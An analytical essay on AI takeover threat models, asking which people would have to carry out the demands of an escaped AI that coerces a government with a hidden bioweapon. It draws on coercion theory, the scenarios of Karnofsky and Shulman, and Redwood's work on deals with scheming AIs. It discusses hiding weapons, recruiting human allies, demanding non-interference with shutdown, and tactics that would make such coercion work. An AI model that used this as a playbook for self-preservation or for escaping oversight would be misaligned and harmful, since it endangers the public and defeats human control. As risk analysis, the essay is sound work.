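# Who would carry out an AI coercer's demands: human cooperation in collecting and implementing concessions

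## What a coercer must collect, and from whom

Coercion means getting somebody to do something by threatening to hurt them if they don't. Writers on AI risk have described how an AI system outside human control might coerce governments, usually by threatening mass death. They have focused mostly on whether the AI could carry out the threat and whether people would believe it. But somebody also has to hand over what the AI wants, and often that person isn't the one who received the threat.

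In a hypothetical case, an AI system that its developer no longer controls contacts the government of a large country. It has hidden the means to kill a great many people, and it reveals enough to convince officials of this. It demands a large block of computing power for its own use and a promise that nobody will shut it down. It also demands that the legislature repeal a law requiring data-centre operators to find out who is renting their machines. The head of government agrees to all three demands.

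At that point the AI has a politician's word and nothing else. A concession (whatever the target of a threat gives up) has three stages. In *agreement*, leaders accept the demand. In *implementation*, other people carry it out. *Persistence* means that the concession stays in force next month and next year. An *implementer* is any person, office, firm or machine whose action the concession needs. For the made-up case the list looks roughly like this:

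| Demand | Agreement | Implementation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Head of government; finance minister; executives of the firm that owns the machines | Government lawyers and procurement officers; engineers who assign the machines and open the network | Technicians who replace failed parts; the electricity company; hardware suppliers; whoever pays the bills |
| Repeal of a law | Head of government; party leaders | Enough legislators to pass the repeal; the regulator that withdraws its rules; inspectors and company staff who stop checking | Later legislatures; courts; regional governments with similar laws |
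| Promise not to shut the AI down | Head of government; military chiefs | Commanders, intelligence officers, police and data-centre staff, who all hold back | The same people and their successors; other governments; private hackers; everyone who supplies the machines |

This applies to a country with an elected legislature and private data centres. A dictator could treat the legislature's vote as a formality, but he would still need electricians and would still need the inspectors to stop inspecting.

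### Two kinds of threat

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of a threat. *Deterrence* is meant to keep the target from doing something. *Compellence*, a word he coined, is meant to make the target do something or give something up. Deterrence works if the target simply refrains, so nobody has to act. A compeller needs the target to start acting, usually by some date, and to continue until it has delivered what was demanded. In the made-up case, the demands for computing power and for repeal are compellence, while "Do not shut me down" appears to be deterrence.

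An *assurance* is the coercer's promise to withhold the harm if the target complies, and a government that doubts the promise has little reason to comply. *Legitimacy* is the belief, among people who receive orders, that whoever gives them has a right to their obedience. Tax offices collect a good deal of money because people accept their authority. An AI coercer would start with little or no legitimacy and would have to rely on that of existing institutions. For example, the engineer who connects the servers gets her instruction from her employer, who got it from a ministry. It is an open question whether she would still accept the instruction's authority if she knew it started with the AI.

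### Where the scenario comes from

No AI system has yet coerced a government in this way, so all the evidence on how it would go is indirect. The scenario comes from thought experiments.

Holden Karnofsky gave one version in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He sets aside why AIs might turn on people and asks whether they could win. His AIs need not be cleverer than skilled humans, but there are very many of them. On his assumptions, the computing power that trained the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, which is one reason to expect computing power to be among a coercer's main demands. People could attack or switch off the servers, so the AIs need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run machines safely. Human allies could rent servers and buy the property in their own names.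 The AIs might win these allies over by deception, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment later. Threats might secure the cooperation of political leaders, or of chief executives whose companies run many AIs. Once the headquarters had enough destructive power and enough human allies, people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Karnofsky says little about the threatened leader. He writes that such cooperation would "open up further strategies", and elsewhere that AIs might threaten people in key positions until the AIs controlled serious military resources, but he doesn't ask whether the soldiers would go along. The comparison with small countries also assumes a lot. A small country has a population that grows food, staffs the power stations and may regard the government as its own, while the AIs' servers would depend on whomever their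 allies could hire.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a rogue AI that could design and credibly demonstrate a lethal, contagious bioweapon and threaten mutual destruction if humanity moved against it. The AI could also steal money and cryptocurrency, hire people for physical labour and as armed guards for its hardware, and ally itself with factions or states, strengthening them in return for protection and resources. In this scenario the bioweapon serves only as a deterrent, and the AI gets people's help through payment or trade. The paper leaves open which people would have to hold back for the deterrent to work, and why guards paid with stolen money would stay at their posts once an army had surrounded the building.

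Carl Shulman, who has written on AI risk for many years, gave a much fuller account in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The AI in his scenario also has a bioweapon that could kill most people. It demands that governments not interfere while it builds robots and infrastructure that can survive without humans. It can threaten to assassinate individual leaders as well as threaten their countries. It can also offer technology to states that lag in AI, in exchange for workers and sites for server farms. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered that each would have to worry about another government accepting first.

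Shulman says the threat alone would not be enough to take over everything, though it could hold off many of the countermeasures that people might otherwise take. For the rest he relies on human factions, citing the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where locals made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that brought down the Aztec empire. Of these writers, he comes closest to naming who would do the work, and his answer is people with reasons of their own. But while the Spaniards' allies already had a quarrel with the Aztecs, an electrician in a threatened country does not usually have a quarrel with her own government that would make her want to work for the AI.

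Open threats are only one way for an AI to gain power in this literature, and perhaps not the most likely. Shulman expects that an AI able to stay hidden would often do so and let people build what it needs. In his account, open threats come from an AI that moves early, for instance because it risks discovery or replacement by a later model. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe people gradually ceding control without a struggle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines an escaped AI that steals funds and blackmails its opponents, and then a more direct version that attacks without bargaining. Coercion therefore fits a period when an AI is strong enough to threaten mass harm but still needs things that only people can give it, since otherwise it would have little reason to make demands.

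### How much human action each concession needs

The demands in the made-up case stand for three kinds of concession: a resource transfer, a policy change and a *hands-off guarantee*, which is a promise not to attack, shut down or interfere with the coercer.

A transfer can need very few people. Karnofsky notes in footnotes to the Cold Takes post that an AI might sign a contract digitally and wire the money itself, and that a customer can generally rent server time without turning up in person. The AI also needs only one willing seller, so nine cloud companies can refuse as long as a tenth agrees. Patel objected that the financial system is full of delays and rules, and that somebody has to open the bank account. Shulman replied that stolen money would pay for quiet, illicit jobs, not a nation-scale military. Money is hard to get back once the recipient has spent it, whereas computing power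 is a service that the data center's owner can stop providing at any time.

Repealing a law requires many people to agree, and some of them can block it alone. It is also hard to do quietly, because legislators vote on the record and have to give voters a reason. Even after a repeal passes, its effect depends on people who had no part in the vote. A cloud company, for example, might keep checking its customers because its insurer or a foreign regulator wants it to. The next legislature can also restore the law.

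The hands-off guarantee requires everyone who is able to act to keep refraining from doing so. This makes it harder to obtain than it seems, although it looks like the easiest concession because it asks people to do nothing.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives some sense of how many people that is. It reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The players doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. They would need network owners to tell them what the AI was doing and companies to help switch off machines, and they expected to need the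 expertise of AI laboratories. They also wanted China to cooperate quickly in locking down networks. In two of the runs they discussed the public, including people who might take matters into their own hands.

A promise to leave the AI alone would require much the same parties to hold back, because each could do it some damage without asking Washington. An AI with copies on thousands of networks can lose a few to defectors, while an AI in a single large data centre might not survive one determined technician. The exercise provides no further evidence about coercion because its AI made no demands and did not communicate, and only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials (the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere).

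Foreign governments are the hardest to bind. In their 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival powers can already sabotage one another's AI projects, through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They add that states have a motive to do so, because a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others. They are discussing AI that states build on purpose, but the same reasoning applies to an AI coercer. A government could promise to keep an AI safe on its own soil and still be unable to stop an attack by a rival that had made no such promise.

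An AI also needs electricity, cooling and replacement hardware, and for now people provide all of these. If they literally left it alone, it would eventually stop. When Patel asked whether global supply chains would make such an AI easy to disrupt, Shulman granted that they were a weakness early on. Large server farms are easy to identify, and he thought a takeover would be most vulnerable in its earliest phases. As an example, he described a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) fill 80 terabytes, running on chips that each have 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 500 to 1,000 chips just to hold the model. A copy can sit unnoticed on cheap hard disks, but it can't run until someone gives it processors. Shulman expected that AIs could later fit many of their abilities into smaller models and design better chips, which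 would loosen the constraint but not remove it at the start.

So for an AI of this kind, the guarantee is only partly deterrence. The AI also needs the utility to keep supplying power, a supplier to ship parts, and somebody to pay them both, and getting them to do so is compellence. It is also unclear what would count as breaking the guarantee. If the electricity company cuts off a customer that hasn't paid, or its workers go on strike, the AI loses power even though the government has attacked nobody. Machines may take over this work in time, and the AI in Shulman's account wants non-interference so that it can reach that point.

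### How a terrorist group differs

Governments have long dealt with coercers they do not recognise, most obviously terrorist groups. A terrorist group differs from an AI coercer in ways that affect compliance. It usually has a *constituency*, the people in whose name it acts and who may support or shelter it. It has spokesmen whom officials can meet, and sometimes a legal party, as the Provisional IRA had in Sinn Féin. Some of the public also accept its cause while rejecting its methods.

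A government that concedes to a terrorist group by freeing prisoners or granting a region autonomy can tell its officials that they are settling a grievance with a community that will still be there afterwards. That community may help carry out the concession, and it will complain if the arrangement lapses. It is disputed how often terrorist groups win concessions even with these advantages. An AI would have to win concessions without them, at least at first.

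Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that traditional defence planning assumes threats come from states or other groups of humans. A rogue AI would be neither. It would have different motives and might not respond to sanctions, legal liability or even force. Their concern is whether a government could deter the AI. Getting the government's own people to obey is a separate problem, and it is harder for the AI because it has no constituency.

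An AI coercer might eventually find human supporters. In the interview with Patel, Shulman imagines AIs asking why they should submit to officials they never elected, and he thinks people should give AIs moral consideration as time goes on. Some people, who may include a few data centre workers, would find the argument persuasive, but nobody knows how many would still accept it from an AI that had just threatened to kill them.

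## Why a government might refuse, or agree and fail to deliver

A government that believes an AI could kill a great many people might still refuse its demands, for instance because it doubts that the AI would spare those people if it complied. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) gives the example of a gunman who says "One more step and I shoot." This threat gives the other person a reason to stop only if the gunman will then hold his fire.

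A promise not to harm those who comply is usually easier to believe in deterrence, because the person making the threat hasn't acted yet and can continue to hold back. A compeller who demands that people move back a mile also has to convince them that he won't then demand a second mile. Schelling thought this was hard to show in advance without a long record of keeping one's word.

### Why strength makes promises harder to believe

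Political scientist Reid Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) argues that even severe and believable threats can fail when the target doubts the coercer's promise to hold back if the target complies. Whatever a coercer does to make its threat more believable tends to make that promise less believable, a problem Pauly calls the *assurance dilemma*. For example, massing troops on a border shows that a state is serious, but it also makes the state look ready to invade.

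Pauly's 2025 book, *The Art of Coercion*, explains why a coercer might punish a target that has complied. Some coercers are insincere and use the talks as cover for an attack they have already decided on. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, gives several reasons a sincere coercer might also fail to hold back. The coercer may have attached several demands to one punishment, so that granting one of them brings no relief. It may have allies who want more and can do the punishing themselves (Pauly calls them spoilers). It may also learn something from the concession that makes it want more. Orders sometimes arrive late, as in 1940, when a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and obtained the city's surrender. His order to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives.

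In the made-up case from the first section, a single threat backs all three demands. If the legislature votes down the repeal, the government can't tell whether it has gained anything by handing over the computing power. Pauly advises coercers to give each demand its own penalty, which they can lift separately. An AI whose main threat is a contagious disease would find that difficult, because it could hardly split an epidemic into separate penalties.

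Pauly's evidence comes mainly from attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. He finds that doubts about assurance held up a bargain more often than doubts about the threat. South African leaders, for example, saw little point in conceding on nuclear weapons while they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after American and British officials spent months persuading Muammar Qaddafi that they did not plan to attack him once he disarmed.

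The four cases are reconstructed from archives and interviews, and the coercer in each was a state with diplomats and a known history. One episode also fits the theory less neatly. In the book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, Pauly reports that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, though nobody had tried to reassure it. He notes that the concession was partial and that the work moved underground. An AI that relied on fear alone might get a similar result, with a government complying where the AI can see while secretly preparing to resist.

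A competing explanation for why threats fail is that coercers ask for too much. *Coercion, Survival, and War* blames policymakers who fail to match their demands to their threats, sometimes by making demands so severe that granting them would endanger the target. A demand for a hands-off guarantee could be this severe. In Shulman's scenario, the AI uses the time it is given to become independent of people. A government that agrees may then be unable to refuse the next demand, much as Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications when it gave up the Sudetenland in 1938. A government could believe that the AI means its promise now and still refuse, because the AI needs human cooperation less each year and so has less reason to keep its word.

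### An experiment with a stronger China

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested part of this argument on the American public. They argue that a more powerful coercer is more likely to win a fight, which makes its threats more credible but its assurances less credible, since it can easily make further demands. A record of restraint after earlier concessions should strengthen its assurances without weakening its threats.

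In a March 2018 survey experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans read a story set in 2025. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to harass American forces in the East China Sea until they leave if Washington refuses. The researchers randomly varied which side had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands or had pressed Vietnam for more.

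Respondents answered as if they were advising the government. They judged how likely China was to act if the United States refused, how likely it was to act even if the United States conceded, and how firmly the United States should resist. Leaving aside the versions of the analysis that adjust for respondents' backgrounds, the average answers shifted as follows:

| What the researchers varied | Belief that China would carry out its threat (five-point scale) | Belief that China would hold back after a concession (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
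|---|---|---|---|
| China had military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China had kept its deal with Vietnam | No detectable change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

So power weakened the assurance, but it strengthened the threat by about twice as much, and on balance people were less willing to resist a stronger China. The record of restraint had a larger effect than power, making respondents about 13% less willing to resist after controlling for background characteristics.

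For an AI coercer, how believable the threat already is may matter more than these averages. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more believable. Cebul and colleagues point out that when a threat is already believable, more power might add little to it while still undermining the promise. If an AI had already shown officials a working weapon, further displays of strength might therefore make them less willing to concede. The experiment didn't test this. Its respondents were also in no danger, and the threat they considered was harassment at sea. The researchers expect elites to react in broadly the same way as the public, and a subset of respondents who more closely resembled policymakers gave similar results, but they weren't making real decisions either.

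### Resisting now to avoid the next demand

A target may also refuse because conceding would damage its reputation. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) tries to explain why states' threats often fail even though they are mostly aimed at much weaker opponents. In his model, a target that concedes gets a reputation for giving in. The coercer can make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong coercers tend to underestimate the damage and offer too little, so the target fights.

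His main example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a new border further from Leningrad. Finland refused, fought for more than three months and then ceded more than Stalin had first demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. In a later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser adds that strength also tempts coercers to make larger and riskier demands. Stalin passed up several chances to accept a Finnish counter-offer, partly because he didn't believe Finland would fight.

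Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is enough. A target that expects more demands whatever it does gains nothing by giving in, whether or not it has a reputation to protect. If Sechser is right, an AI could get a target to comply by asking for less, or by offering medicines or technology in exchange. But if the target is really worried that the AI will keep making demands, gifts won't remove that worry.

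Treisman (2004) argues in *Rational Appeasement* against the presumption that conceding invites more trouble. He models a state with limited resources and several challengers, which may need to concede to one of them to deter the others. When fighting would harm the state enough, every stable outcome in his models includes some concession. A threat of mass death certainly raises that harm. But the state in his models concedes to save its strength for other disputes, and a government facing an AI that could overwhelm it later may have no more important dispute to save its strength for.

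### Leaders who can't deliver

So far we have treated the government as a single decision-maker, which real governments aren't. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a *two-level game*, in which a leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. Any deal struck at the first table needs ratification at the second, by which Putnam means any domestic decision needed to endorse the deal or put it into effect. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and the labour unions won't cooperate, then in his terms ratification has failed, whether or not there was a vote.

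Putnam calls the deals that people at home would accept the *win-set*. A threat of mass death could enlarge it, because people are choosing between the deal on offer and no deal, and they might accept terms they would otherwise find outrageous. This is probably the best reason to expect an AI's threat to work, but it applies only if people know about the threat. If the head of government keeps it secret, legislators see only an odd proposal to stop checking who rents computers. If the government announces it, opposition parties, courts and foreign governments join the argument. Putnam mentions that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted their arms-for-hostages deal in the 1980s, and that it collapsed once the public found out.

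He also distinguishes two ways of breaking an agreement. In voluntary defection, a leader cheats because cheating pays. In *involuntary defection*, the leader meant to keep the agreement but couldn't get it carried out. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for instance, American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. At the Bonn summit of 1978, other governments worried more that President Carter couldn't deliver on his energy promises than that he would cheat on them.

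Such doubts can stop a leader from agreeing at all. To illustrate with invented numbers, let *H* = 100 be the size of the threatened harm and *C* = 20 the government's loss from conceding. If the government refuses, the AI inflicts the harm with probability *p* = 0.5. If the government delivers everything, the AI still inflicts the harm with probability *r* = 0.1. Other people carry out the concession with probability *s*. Suppose the AI treats a failed delivery as a refusal, and the government loses *C* whether or not delivery succeeds, because leaders use up political support and hand over some of the goods before delivery stalls.

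The expected loss from refusing is *pH*, or 50. The expected loss from agreeing is

*C* + *srH* + (1 − *s*)*pH* = 20 + 10*s* + 50(1 − *s*) = 70 − 40*s*.

Agreeing is better only when

*s* > *C* / ((*p* − *r*)*H*) = 20/40 = 0.5.

A leader who thinks the concession has a 40% chance of being delivered should refuse, even though full delivery would cut the expected loss from 50 to 30. Modest doubt about each demand can bring the chance of full delivery, *s*, close to that level. If the AI insists on all three demands in the made-up case and each has an independent 80% chance of being met, *s* is about 0.51. A fourth demand with the same chance would lower it to 0.41.

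The conclusion depends on the other numbers too. If *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold for *s* rises to 1, and agreeing isn't worthwhile even if delivery is certain. If the harm is ten times larger and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 0.05, and leaders should agree even when they expect to fail. This second result, which would favor an AI that threatens mass death, assumes that the loss from conceding stays at 20. If the concession would leave the AI beyond anyone's control, that loss might also be ten times larger, which would bring the threshold back to 0.5.

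The calculation also depends on the assumption that the government loses *C* even when delivery fails. If it lost *C* only on delivery, *s* would drop out of the calculation, and a leader with no confidence in his own officials would lose nothing by agreeing. An AI should expect some promises that leaders don't believe their officials will carry out, since a leader under threat may well think he can gain time by agreeing.

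### What an AI could promise

The example also assumed that the AI punishes failure exactly as it punishes refusal. Suppose instead that it inflicted the harm with probability 0.3 after an honest but failed attempt. The expected loss from agreeing would be 50 − 20*s*, so any chance of success, however small, would make an attempt worthwhile. A coercer that can tell incapacity from sabotage therefore gets more agreements. But if officials know that it forgives honest failures, they have a reason to fail on purpose and blame the legislature.

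An AI might be better than a foreign government at telling the two kinds of defection apart. It could perhaps compare official messages with what the machines are doing. It would still fail in some cases. If a data centre delivers 60% of the promised computing power, the cause may be a shortage of parts, or a technician who takes three days over a one-day repair because she hates what she is doing. Putnam concedes that the two kinds can be hard to separate even between human governments that have known each other for decades.

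The AI's record is another weakness. In the survey experiment, a single deal kept for five years improved China's reputation. An AI that has just escaped from its developer has no such record as a coercer, and officials know that it broke out and hid a weapon. Years of useful work as a commercial product might help, but people could easily conclude that it had only been waiting. It could try to build a record by making a small demand and then visibly leaving the target alone. That takes time, and an AI that has come into the open because it fears discovery or replacement may not have enough.

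It is also unclear who would be making the promise. An AI can run as many copies, and the government would want to know whether a promise from one copy binds the rest. *Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, covers a related problem: whether a developer could strike deals with a *schemer*, an AI that secretly works against its developer while appearing to cooperate. One difficulty is that a model normally forgets a negotiation once the conversation ends. Redwood suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts or training the model on documents about it, but is unsure how well either would work. It also warns that a model may behave like different characters in different contexts, with only some of them inclined to honour the deal.

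Those remedies depend on a developer that controls the model's prompts and training. A government dealing with an escaped AI would have to take the AI's word that its copies had received the message. Successors pose a harder problem. Redwood argues that if training produces misaligned goals more or less at random, two generations of AI are unlikely to have the same goals. A later model might not feel bound by its predecessor's promise. In Pauly's terms, every copy with access to the weapon and every later AI with a weapon of its own is a possible spoiler. An AI that tightly controls its copies would have less of this problem than one spread across thousands of networks, but spreading protects an AI from being shut down.

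With one kind of threat, an AI could make a fairly believable promise not to strike if the government complies. Pauly observes that a target is most reassured when complying removes the coercer's reason to carry out the threat. In 2016 Turkey's president threatened to put Syrian refugees on buses to the European Union unless the EU helped pay for their care. Once the money had paid for their housing in Turkey, he had less reason to send them on. Similarly, an AI might threaten to strike only if people try to shut it down. If self-preservation really is its only motive, leaving it alone removes its reason to strike. Officials would then find it easier to guarantee that they will leave the AI alone than to agree to a demand for more machines, provided they believe what it says about its motives.

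### What a government could promise

The AI also has to trust the government. A hands-off guarantee has to hold for years, and the present government can promise only for itself. An AI has some reason to discount such promises, because states have broken very similar ones to each other after new leaders took office. Eight years after Libya gave up its weapons programmes in return for being left alone, American and British aircraft helped to topple Qaddafi. In 2018 the Trump administration reimposed sanctions on Iran that its predecessor had waived under the 2015 nuclear deal.

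Fear of being seen as unreliable sometimes stops states from breaking agreements. Putnam notes that Germany and Japan carried out their side of the Bonn agreement more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. Carter could have accepted their concessions and done nothing in return, yet almost nobody in his administration treated the pledge as irrelevant, because breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic damage. A government that broke a promise to a murderous AI would probably face the opposite reaction, and its voters and allies might be delighted.

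Redwood regards the credibility of human promises as the main obstacle even to friendly deals, in which a developer pays an AI to reveal that it is misaligned or to stop sabotaging safety research. AIs aren't legal persons, so they can't sue for breach of contract. They may also know that developers train and test them on invented facts, which makes it hard for them to recognise a real offer. Redwood proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money on the AI's behalf, so that the AI would rely more on the trustees than on the company. Much of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would be paid only if humans were still in charge by then, which would give it a reason to behave in the meantime.

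Very little of this carries over to extortion. Trustees are useful because courts and the public are willing to let them do their job. It is hard to imagine a court enforcing a trust for an AI that had threatened a massacre, or many people volunteering to serve on its board. Redwood also expects human promises to become more credible as concern for the welfare of AIs spreads, and a threat of mass killing would presumably reduce that concern. The AI also would not be waiting for a reward from a future that people control, since the extortion is meant to free it from their control.

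A later government would keep to the guarantee mostly because of the threat itself. As long as the weapon still worked, a new president could repeat the old one's calculation and reach the same answer. Meanwhile, scientists would be looking for a vaccine and intelligence agencies would be looking for the weapon. The AI can foresee this, so it might also demand a halt to that research, which is the kind of further demand that leaders feared when they hesitated over the first one.

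### Monitoring, instalments and one-way concessions

A capable AI would presumably look for ways around these problems, and might start by monitoring compliance more closely. Monitoring would let it punish sabotage while excusing accidents, and might discourage officials from stalling, but it can't supply a missing transformer or a legislative majority. Monitoring also makes one of Pauly's problems worse, because a target that lets inspectors in may reveal information that leads to new demands. Iraq's disclosures in the 1990s tended to match what Saddam Hussein thought his opponents already knew. Pauly's remedy is for the coercer to tell the target in advance how much it knows, as the United States and Britain did with Libya in 2003. An AI could do the same, though a government that learned how much the AI had read might try to cut off its access, for example by changing passwords.

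Exchanging in instalments would be better than a single exchange of everything for a promise. The government hands over a small block of computing power, the AI gives up part of its weapon or reveals where some of it is, and they repeat. Neither side risks much at any step, and the AI builds the record of restraint it lacked at the start. But the AI loses leverage at each step, and if it gives up the last of the weapon, nothing protects it from the government. It would want to keep part of the weapon, and the government would know that it had. People may also be unable to check that a piece of the weapon is gone if the AI can make or store another one elsewhere. Instalments might still be enough for modest concessions.

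The AI could also prefer concessions that nobody can take back. Once it has spent money or copied a file, it doesn't need the next government's cooperation, so persistence is no longer a problem and the concession only has to be implemented once. But this raises *C* for the government, because a leader who can't reverse a mistake has more reason to refuse at the start. Computing power can't be conceded irreversibly in this way, since a president who regrets the deal can still have it cut off.

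## Why officials and publics obey, and when they stop

The chance that a leader's promise is carried out, *s* in the earlier calculation, depends on people the AI may never have contacted, such as procurement officers, network engineers and police commanders. They get their instructions from people they already work for. Political theorists have long argued about why people follow such instructions. One old answer, which would be bad for an AI coercer, is that rulers have only the power that other people give them by cooperating.

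### Power as other people's cooperation

In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie, in *Anti-Dictator*, asked why a million people would put up with a single tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". He argued that the tyrant would fall if they stopped supporting him, without anyone having to attack him. He thought they keep supporting him because so many of them gain something from his rule. The tyrant listens to five or six people, six hundred profit under those six, six thousand hold posts under the six hundred, and so on down to millions. Obedience in a country that had lost a war surprised La Boétie less, because people often have to obey force.

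David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. People may think that the government is good for them, or that it has a right to rule. Hume thought a ruler could not rely on fear alone, because one man's bodily strength doesn't reach very far. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead the mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule, by their opinion.

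An AI with a contagious weapon would not have that limitation. Hannah Arendt's *Reflections on Violence* (1969) distinguishes power from violence. Power, in her sense, is people's ability to act together, which needs numbers. Violence needs implements, and up to a point one person with a machine gun can do without numbers. She wrote that a gun produces instant obedience but can never produce power. Even a totalitarian ruler depends on secret police and informers, and an invader looks at once for local collaborators to govern through. The longer version of her essay, *On Violence* (1969), adds that a tyrant may need only a few helpers. Arendt thought that one invention, robot soldiers, could remove the need for helpers altogether by letting one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased.

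A disease that an AI can release on its own comes close to that push-button. But the AI in the made-up case also wants servers, which need people to do maintenance such as replacing cooling pumps. The argument from cooperation therefore gives little reason to doubt that such an AI could carry out its threat, but more reason to doubt that it could collect what it asked for.

Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, turned the idea into a theory of how to bring governments down. He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. The AI can punish and has plenty of knowledge of its own. It is demanding material resources, and it has almost no authority, helpers, or habits and beliefs in its favour. Sharp adds that rulers need more than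 grudging, outward compliance from their helpers, and that a bureaucracy can refuse instructions. He also thinks refusal works only if many people refuse together and keep refusing when punished. Rulers can deal one by one with subjects who have no organisations of their own.

Brian Martin (1989) points out in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a sympathetic critique, that Sharp's theory divides society into rulers and subjects, while in a typical bureaucracy nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Workers can in principle walk out of a factory, but in practice the owner hires replacements, and the police remove anyone who tries to take over the building. Martin also observes that the theory works best when there is an obvious oppressor. If the AI's demands arrive as work orders from a ministry, most of the people carrying them out won't see an oppressor.

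### Legitimacy, taxes and the police

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, explained why an order from a ministry has this effect. He studied how likely a particular group of people is to obey a particular command. A ruler of many people normally needs a staff that reliably carries out orders. Habit, affection, ideals and pay can all tie the staff to its chief, but Weber thought that even together they were not reliable enough, and that the staff normally also believes the chief has a right to command.

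That belief can rest on tradition, on the exceptional qualities of a leader (charisma), or on law. An AI working through a government would rely on the third kind. Officials owe obedience to the legal order, though, and obey a superior only within the limits of his office. A minister can lawfully buy computing power, but he probably can't lawfully order the police to ignore an attempted mass murder, which is roughly what a hands-off guarantee would require of them. The repeal in the made-up case is hard to pass, but once it has passed, an inspector who stops checking customers is obeying the law.

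Weber accepts that some people who submit to a ruler only pretend to believe in his right to rule, and that others submit because they see no alternative. He gives the example of a Bedouin chief who collects payments from every caravan that passes his stronghold. The travellers don't belong to any group he leads, but he needs followers to help him make them pay. Weber also allows that a ruler may be so dominant, and his subjects so helpless, that he can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards them. He still needs some basis for his authority over his own staff. An AI coercer might be able to treat the public this way, but the staff carrying out its demands would at first be employed by someone else.

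Tax payment depends on both belief and force. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi called most of it *quasi-voluntary compliance*, because people choose to pay but the state punishes those it catches not paying. According to the summary of her argument in *Citizen Compliance*, taxpayers' willingness to pay depends on believing that the rulers will keep their side of the bargain and that other citizens are paying too. Scholz (2003) similarly hypothesised that people obey tax law to the extent that other citizens and government institutions meet their own obligations.

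It would be hard for an AI to convince people either that it will keep its bargain, which the previous section covered, or that others are complying too. A cloud company that gives up a tenth of its machines will want to know whether its competitors are doing the same, and governments will want to know this about each other. A tax office can reassure people who pay by catching those who don't, but an AI whose only punishment is an epidemic can't penalise one company for holding back.

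Even keeping every promise might not make an AI coercer legitimate. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) traces the sense of obligation to obey to trustworthy government and fair procedures. Levi (2019) later described trustworthiness as at best necessary for legitimacy, but not sufficient. People can rely on a protection racket to leave paying customers alone without thinking it has any right to the money.

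The evidence on fair procedures comes largely from research on courts and police. In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to comply with the law, and their views of legitimacy depended on whether procedures seemed fair. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) reviews the later literature and concludes that legitimacy influences compliance more than fear of punishment does. Fear does have an effect, but it is usually weak. In one study of drug laws he cites, people's estimates of how likely punishment was accounted for about 5% of the variation in drug use.

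Tyler grants that an authority with enough power and surveillance can get immediate compliance without any public support, but because it isn't building legitimacy, it has to keep the surveillance going indefinitely. That is a serious burden for a police force but may be a lighter one for an AI that can read millions of messages, so this part of his argument could apply poorly to an AI coercer. The people he surveyed in Chicago were also answering questions about everyday laws and a government they mostly accepted, and nobody had threatened them with mass death.

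### Obedience without consent

Other writers explain obedience with little reference to anyone's right to rule. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson compared roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a stationary bandit who controls one territory. The stationary bandit does better by taking less, since people who keep part of their harvest will plant again next year. Suppose a territory produces 100 units when he takes nothing, and one unit less for each percent of output he takes. He collects the most by taking 50%, which gives him 25 of the 50 units produced. He also gains by keeping other bandits out and maintaining order. His subjects may hate him, but they keep working because they are better off than they would be under roving bandits.

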